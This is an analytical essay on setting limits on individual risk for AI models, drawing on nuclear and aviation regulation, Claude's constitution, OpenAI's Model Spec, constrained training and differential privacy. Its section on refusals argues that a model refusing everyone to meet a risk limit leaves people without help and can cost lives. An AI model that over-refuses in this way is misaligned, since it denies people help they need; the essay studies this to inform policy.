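Experts from AI companies and the nuclear and aviation industries discussed thresholds at the AI Action Summit in 2025. According to the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, participants noted that developers' thresholds often cover the same risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that act autonomously. Some doubted that AI could have numerical limits like those in aviation, since models change quickly, have many uses and have caused few recorded accidents. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it.

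The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) helps developers show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. It names four risks that developers must assess: weapons of the kinds just listed, cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, and harmful manipulation. Developers define tiers for each risk based on what a model can do, and may add estimates of the risk. The Act's rules for "high-risk" systems require that any remaining risk be "judged to be acceptable", but they don't give a figure either.

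An individual limit would be a poor substitute for thresholds based on large-scale harm. Suppose a model raises the annual chance of a biological attack by one percentage point, and the attack would kill 8 million of the world's 8 billion people at random. Each person's added risk is 1 in 100,000 a year, a tenth of HSE's limit for the public, but the expected toll is 80,000 deaths a year. Thresholds for large-scale harm, in turn, can miss serious risks to individuals. A model that can't build a weapon or break into a computer can still give dangerous advice to people in a mental health crisis.

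### Responses as policies

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026 version) describes how the company wants its models to behave. It suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message, because its decisions about how to respond are "more like policies than individual choices". If 1,000 people ask which household chemicals produce a dangerous gas when mixed, most are probably curious or worried about safety, and the information is easy to find. Claude can therefore tell them what not to mix. It should be more hesitant if the message asks for step-by-step instructions for making the gas.

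The constitution adds that some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should refuse them even if only one in a million users could use them to harm others. This figure is a share of senders, so it isn't comparable with a potential victim's one-in-a-million risk. If one in a million senders would use the answer to start an epidemic, the victims could outnumber the senders. The constitution also allows Claude to do some tasks that most senders would misuse, if the possible harm is small or the benefit to the other users is large.

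Anthropic's approach is closer to cost-benefit analysis than to a limit. Anthropic lists factors that affect how much weight a harm should get, including how likely and severe it is, how many people it affects, whether they consented and how vulnerable they are. Claude then weighs the harm against the benefits of responding. A large enough benefit to others could therefore outweigh the risk to a vulnerable user.

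One rule in the constitution works more like a guaranteed minimum. Businesses that build products on Claude can restrict what it discusses, but if someone's life is at risk, Claude should always refer users to emergency services or give basic safety information.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) listed preventing serious harm to users or others as one of several goals that can conflict. OpenAI reorganised the current version, dated October 2026, around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and minimising harm (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, describes the spec's contents as deontological principles and rules of action, in contrast to the emphasis on character in Claude's constitution.

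A general rule applies to everyone whose conversation it covers, but it can be deontological without capping anyone's risk. A model might follow a ban on encouraging self-harm in 999 conversations out of 1,000, and the ban doesn't determine how often any one user can receive a reply that breaks it.

### Defining the limit

A behaviour policy is the general way a developer trains a model to respond, seen as one choice that applies to all its users. For a person i and a behaviour policy p, let

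r<sub>i</sub>(p) = i's annual risk of death or serious harm under p − i's annual risk without AI models

An individual risk limit L then requires, for every person i,

r<sub>i</sub>(p) ≤ L

The risk covers a year of conversations, so a developer can't comply just by keeping each reply harmless on its own. Anthropic warns that users may split a harmful task into innocent-looking parts. A vulnerable user's risk can also build up over months.

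In the second term of the definition, the person still has search engines, books and doctors. Information that is easy to find elsewhere therefore adds little risk, which fits the constitution's advice to consider what difference Claude's help would make. If the comparison included other companies' models, each company could argue that its users would get the same dangerous advice from a competitor. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies could then all behave recklessly, partly because each expected the others to.

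The formula counts the net change in a person's risk, as agencies usually do. If a model persuades a man to see a doctor about a lump and later encourages him to try a dangerous diet, the good advice offsets the bad in his own r<sub>i</sub>(p), but it can't offset harm to anyone else.

The limit should cover third parties as well as users. Suppose 200,000 people a year ask a model where a former partner lives, and 1 in 10,000 of them uses the answer to kill her. Answering these requests causes 20 deaths a year and gives each woman a 1 in 10,000 risk of being killed. She gains nothing from the answer and never agreed to the risk. A regulator could reasonably set a stricter limit for people like her than for users, just as HSE's limit for the public is stricter than its limit for workers.

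Under its constitution, Claude should respect a person's decision to do something legal but very dangerous, though it may express concern. If a climber would have made the same climb anyway, a model that answers his questions adds nothing to his risk. If the model persuaded him to climb, his risk counts toward the limit unless the regulator lets adults waive it. Such a waiver would be hard to justify for someone in a suicidal crisis, who may no longer consent by morning.

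The limit should cover all of a company's models together, as a limit for an industrial site covers everything the site releases. Anthropic says its constitution is for its general-access models and that some specialised models don't fully fit it, so one company may have several behaviour policies. People also use models from more than one company, so each company's limit would have to be a share of the person's exposure budget.

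The hardest choice is how to describe the person, which is the reference-class problem again. A suicidal user and a pharmacist who ask the same question about a drug get the same risk estimate if the calculation uses only that message, but very different estimates if it also uses their earlier messages.

A workable rule would use what the developer knows or could find out with reasonable effort. Under its constitution, Claude already adjusts its responses to what it knows about users. For example, it should be more willing to answer a question about medication thresholds if the business running the service says that it works with intensive care teams, and should probably decline if the business warns that users may be emotionally vulnerable. If the rule covered only what the developer already knows, a developer could meet the limit by ignoring signs of distress. But including what it could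 find out might push developers to collect more data about their users' mental health, so privacy law would have to restrict which efforts count as reasonable.

The developer can also see patterns across many interactions that a model can't see in a single conversation, and Anthropic gives this as a reason for issuing guidelines to Claude. Only someone who can see those patterns could discover that one kind of user is bearing most of the risk.

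### A billion users

Suppose a model has a billion users and adds an average of one in a million to their annual risk of death. HSE would call a risk that low broadly acceptable for one person. But it means 1,000 deaths a year, and the average does not show who bears the risk:

| How the risk falls | Highest added annual risk | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly on all users | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
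| Entirely on 1.5 million vulnerable users | 667 in a million | 1,000 |
| On the same 1.5 million, with a limit of 100 in a million | 100 in a million | 150 |
| Evenly on all users, at that limit | 100 in a million | 100,000 |

In the second row, each vulnerable user has an added risk of about 7 in 10,000, nearly seven times HSE's limit for the public. Applying that limit would prevent 850 of the 1,000 deaths. The last row complies with the limit even though 100,000 people die. A regulator would therefore also need a limit on total deaths, like the collective limit for rocket launches.

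The 1.5 million vulnerable users are 0.15% of the total, a percentage OpenAI published in October 2025 in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*. OpenAI estimated that about this share of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week, or about 1.2 million of around 800 million users at the time, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.

The figure doesn't show that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal, because OpenAI had no comparison group of similar people without access to it. People who already have suicidal thoughts may turn to a chatbot because it is available at night and won't tell their family. OpenAI also counted conversations, not deaths, and some of those conversations may have prevented a death. The number of people affected over a whole year is probably higher than in any one week, since some people are in crisis only briefly.

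The number of deaths among users may not reveal the risk a model adds either. The World Health Organization counts more than 720,000 suicides a year, or about 9 per 100,000 people. At that rate, about 90,000 of a billion users would die by suicide each year even if the model had no effect. If the model caused 1,000 more, the total would rise by about 1%, which would be easy to miss among ordinary year-to-year changes.

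The figure does show that a very large number of people in danger use the product, so a developer can't dismiss them as a rare exception. It also makes the limit more demanding. A model could lower the average risk in this group while raising the risk for some members, such as people whose delusions it confirms.

### When refusing is dangerous

A developer could try to comply with a risk limit by making its model refuse anything that might be dangerous. Anthropic tells Claude never to treat an unhelpful response as automatically safe, because a refusal may leave people without information or support they need.

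Imagine that 10 million people a year ask a model how much of a common painkiller is dangerous. Of these, 20,000 are thinking about suicide, and a plain answer raises each one's risk of death by 1 in 1,000. For everyone else, a plain answer lowers the risk of death by 5 in a million by preventing accidental overdoses. Suppose the model could recognise half of the suicidal users from what they had written earlier, and offer them support without giving the dose.

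| | Refuse everyone | Answer everyone | Answer unless there are signs of suicidal intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicides the answer contributes to | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| Accidental deaths it prevents | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Deaths compared with refusing | – | 30 fewer | 40 fewer |
| Highest added risk to a recognisable group | 0 | 10 in 10,000 | 0 |

A limit of 1 in 10,000 rules out answering everyone, because the suicidal users the model could recognise would face ten times that risk. It permits the selective policy, which is also the best of the three on a cost-benefit analysis. The 10,000 suicidal users the model doesn't recognise still have an added risk of 1 in 1,000, but the developer has no reasonable way to distinguish them from the other people asking. People without warning signs, including these users, are on average safer than they would be without the model.

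If the developer couldn't recognise any of the suicidal users, it would have to choose between the first two policies, and both would comply with the limit. If it could recognise them but couldn't give them a different answer, the limit would require it to refuse everyone, which would lead to 30 more deaths than answering everyone.

Whether the limit covers harm from a refusal depends on what the person's risk is compared with. Suppose it is compared with the risk they would have faced without AI. A man who has taken too many tablets asks the model for help, is refused and decides to wait. If he would otherwise have phoned a poison information line, the refusal has raised his risk, so it counts. If he would otherwise have done nothing, his risk is the same and the refusal doesn't count. Under this comparison, the limit restricts making people worse off but doesn't give anyone a right to be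 rescued.

A regulator could count more refusals as adding risk by comparing each person's risk with their risk under the response that would be best for them. But in the example, a refusal would then add only 5 in a million to an ordinary user's risk, well below a limit of 1 in 10,000. A model that refused everyone would still comply, although 50 people would die who could have lived. An individual limit on its own favours refusing because the harm from refusing is spread over so many people that the limit barely restricts it, while the harm from answering falls on a small group.

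A separate duty to provide essential help would protect people more directly. The constitution's rule about emergency services is a limited duty of this kind. Under it, even a customer service chatbot instructed to discuss only parcel deliveries would at least tell the man with the tablets whom to call.

### Checking the risk

If a tester observes n person-years without a single death caused by the model, the highest annual risk consistent with that result at 95% confidence is about

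3 ÷ n

The tester therefore needs about 3 million person-years with no such death to show that the average risk is below one in a million. A service with a billion users accumulates that in about a day. A group that makes up 0.15% of users takes two years, during which all users together accumulate 2 billion person-years, and developers often replace a model sooner than that. The group takes about a week to accumulate the 30,000 person-years needed to show that its risk is below 1 in 10,000.

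These calculations assume that someone can tell which deaths the model caused. Usually nobody can, so a tester has to compare death rates between the model's users and similar non-users, or between users of one version and users of another. The table below shows how many people a one-year study would need in each of its two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the added risk, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The background risk for vulnerable users is an assumption.

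| Users | Background annual risk | Added risk | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users, suicides only | 9 in 100,000 | 1 in a million | 1.1 billion |
| Vulnerable users | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 12 million |
| Vulnerable users | 1 in 100 | 6.7 in 10,000 | 280,000 |

The first study would need more people than the model has users, and the second would need a much larger number of vulnerable users than the example has. The third is possible in theory, but it would detect only a risk well above the limit. The developer also couldn't ethically give one group a version it expected to be more dangerous, though it could compare the current version with one it hoped was safer.

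A more practical method is to estimate the steps that lead to harm, as EPA does when it multiplies a concentration by a unit risk. For a vulnerable user, the calculation could be

annual risk = risky conversations a year × share with a harmful reply × chance that a harmful reply causes death

If a person has 50 risky conversations a year, the model gives a harmful reply in 1 in 1,000 of them, and each harmful reply has a 1 in 100 chance of causing death, the person's annual risk of death from these replies is 5 in 10,000. To lower this to 1 in 10,000, the developer has to reduce the rate of harmful replies to 1 in 5,000 risky conversations. Testers could confirm with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than that by running about 15,000 independent test conversations without a harmful reply.

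The regulator would then enforce a limit on the share of harmful replies, just as it might enforce a limit on the concentration of benzene. Koessler and colleagues similarly recommend using a risk threshold to set a threshold for something that testers can measure. Developers already run such tests. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 91% of a set of test conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77% for the previous version. The tests were deliberately hard, so a 9% failure rate doesn't mean that 9% of ordinary conversations went wrong.

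The chance that a harmful reply causes death is still a guess, and two experts could easily disagree about it by a factor of ten. Test conversations may also be easier than real ones. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. If failures cluster in long conversations, an overall failure rate of 1 in 5,000 could mean that most users never see a harmful reply while one user sees dozens. Testers would have to simulate months of use by the same vulnerable person, as well as sampling 15,000 unrelated conversations.

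AI developers would have at least as strong an incentive to produce low estimates as polluters do, because the developers hold most of the data. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check companies' estimates or require outside assessors. An inspector can measure the air beside a factory without the owner's help, but she can't read users' conversations unless the company gives her access.

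### Training for the worst-off person

Developers can build a constraint on harm into training. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai and colleagues trained one model to score how helpful a reply was and another to score how harmful it was. They then trained a language model to give the most helpful replies it could on average, while keeping the average harm score below a chosen level. If H(p) is the average helpfulness of a policy and r<sub>i</sub>(p) stands in for the harm score, the task is to

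choose the p with the largest H(p), subject to: average of r<sub>i</sub>(p) ≤ c

This resembles the rule for applying an individual risk limit, except that it limits the average risk across users instead of the maximum. If c is one in a million and there are a billion users, a policy that is certain to kill 1,000 of them and harmless to everyone else would comply.

Researchers have developed two stricter kinds of constraint. One protects the worst-off group and the other protects the worst-off share of people, whoever they are:

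| Constraint | What has to stay below the level | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Mean risk of all users | A small group bears all the risk |
| Worst group | Mean risk of every group on a list | The list omits a group, or the risk is uneven within one |
| Tail | Mean risk of the worst-off 0.15%, for example | A few people within that 0.15% bear most of the risk |
| Individual limit | Every person's risk | Nobody can estimate each person's risk well |

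In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) trained image and text classifiers to reduce the error of whichever group was doing worst at the time. This alone did little for large networks, which could fit the training examples almost perfectly and still fail on new examples from the worst group. When the researchers also did more to stop the networks from memorising examples, accuracy for the worst group was 10 to 40 percentage points higher than with ordinary training. In *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, Ramesh and colleagues (2024) applied a similar idea to language models, giving more weight in training to groups whose preferences the model served badly.

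A risk limit would require the list of groups to include people such as teenagers who talk to the model about self-harm. The developer would need enough examples from each group, and smaller groups give less reliable estimates. Even then, the constraint would limit only each group's average risk. If 1.5 million vulnerable users have an average risk of exactly 1 in 10,000, a tenth of them could each have a risk of 1 in 1,000 while the others have none.

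A tail constraint doesn't need a list. It commonly uses a measure called conditional value at risk, which is the average of the worst results beyond a chosen point. In *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2024), Chaudhary and colleagues used it to make rare but very toxic outputs less common. A constraint on the average already implies a weak tail constraint. If the average for all users is at most one in a million, the average for the worst-off 0.15% can't exceed

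1 in a million ÷ 0.0015 ≈ 667 in a million

which is the figure for vulnerable users in the second row of the billion-user example. A direct tail constraint could lower it to 100 in a million.

A developer has to apply the tail constraint to people's risks rather than to their outcomes. If 1,000 people die, the worst outcomes are 1,000 deaths whether the model put everyone at a small risk or 1.5 million people at a large one, so a constraint on the worst outcomes can't distinguish the first two rows of that example. The tail constraint also does little to protect an individual if the developer applies it to single replies, because it may treat a hundred moderately bad replies to one person the same as one such reply to each of a hundred people.

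All of these methods depend on the harm scores and the training conversations. A constraint that holds in training may fail after release, when people bring problems the developer hadn't thought of.

### A cap that someone can prove

Statisticians already have one provable cap on a risk to each person, called differential privacy. Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith introduced it in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (2006). It limits what a person risks by letting an organisation include their data in an analysis. Let M be a method with some built-in randomness, and let D and D′ be two sets of data that differ only in one person's data. The method satisfies differential privacy if, for every set of possible results S,

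Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × Pr[M(D′) in S]

The number ε (epsilon) sets how strong the protection is. At zero, the results don't depend on any one person's data, and higher values give weaker protection.

A survey about illegal drugs can use coins to limit what each answer reveals about the person who gave it. Each person tosses a coin in private and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they toss again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone who has taken drugs answers "yes" with probability 3/4, and someone who hasn't, with probability 1/4. Either answer is at most three times as likely from one of these people as from the other, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. The researcher can still estimate how common drug use is, because she knows how many false answers the coins produce on average.

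The definition also caps the added risk of any later harm from the published results, such as losing a job. If the person's risk would be q without their data in the analysis, including the data adds at most

(e<sup>ε</sup> − 1) × q

For q = 1 in 10,000, this gives:

| ε | Most that taking part can add to the risk |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 in a million |
| 0.1 | 11 in a million |
| 1 | 172 in a million |
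| 2 | 639 in a million |

The cap is a multiple of the person's existing risk, so it allows a larger increase for people who were already in more danger. With an ε of 0.01, someone whose risk was 1 in 100 could face an added risk of 1 in 10,000, a hundred times as much as in the first row of the table. An individual risk limit would give both people the same maximum. The values of ε also add up when an organisation analyses the same data repeatedly, so the organisation has to keep a budget for each person.

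Developers can train language models this way. In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a billion-parameter model trained with an ε of at most 2 and a tiny allowed probability that the guarantee fails. The guarantee applied to each passage of 1,024 tokens, which are words or parts of words. Someone whose writing filled many passages had weaker protection, so the protection a provable cap gives one person depends on what the developer counts as one unit.

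The proof is possible because the designer adds the randomness and knows its exact probabilities. The proof doesn't depend on how people behave or what an attacker already knows. The comparison is also precise, since one person's data is either in the set or not. By contrast, r<sub>i</sub>(p) depends on how a distressed person reacts to a reply, which the developer can't calculate or control.

Differential privacy also doesn't prevent every harm an analysis might cause a person. If a medical study shows that smoking causes cancer, an insurer may charge a smoker more, whether or not he took part. A model whose training protected everyone's data perfectly could still give one of its users fatal advice. Differential privacy makes the results almost the same with or without any one person's data, whereas a useful reply has to depend on what the user wrote.

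A developer could adapt the mathematics by comparing a new policy with a cautious reference model. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) did something similar for copyright by limiting how far a model's output could differ from that of a model trained without a particular work. Suppose that, after any message, the new policy is never more than e<sup>ε</sup> times as likely as the reference model to give any particular reply. Over n replies, no harm to the user can then be more than e<sup>nε</sup> times as likely as with the reference model. This bound holds for every user, however vulnerable, and the developer doesn't need to know who they are.

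For someone who receives 1,000 replies a year, an ε of 0.001 gives a factor of about 2.7. If the reference model's replies had a one-in-a-million chance of causing that person's death in a year, the new policy's replies would have a chance of at most 2.7 in a million. But the developer would first have to show that the reference model was that safe for the most vulnerable user, and would face the measurement problem again. With an ε that small, the new policy could also hardly differ from the reference model in any single reply, so it could hardly be more helpful.
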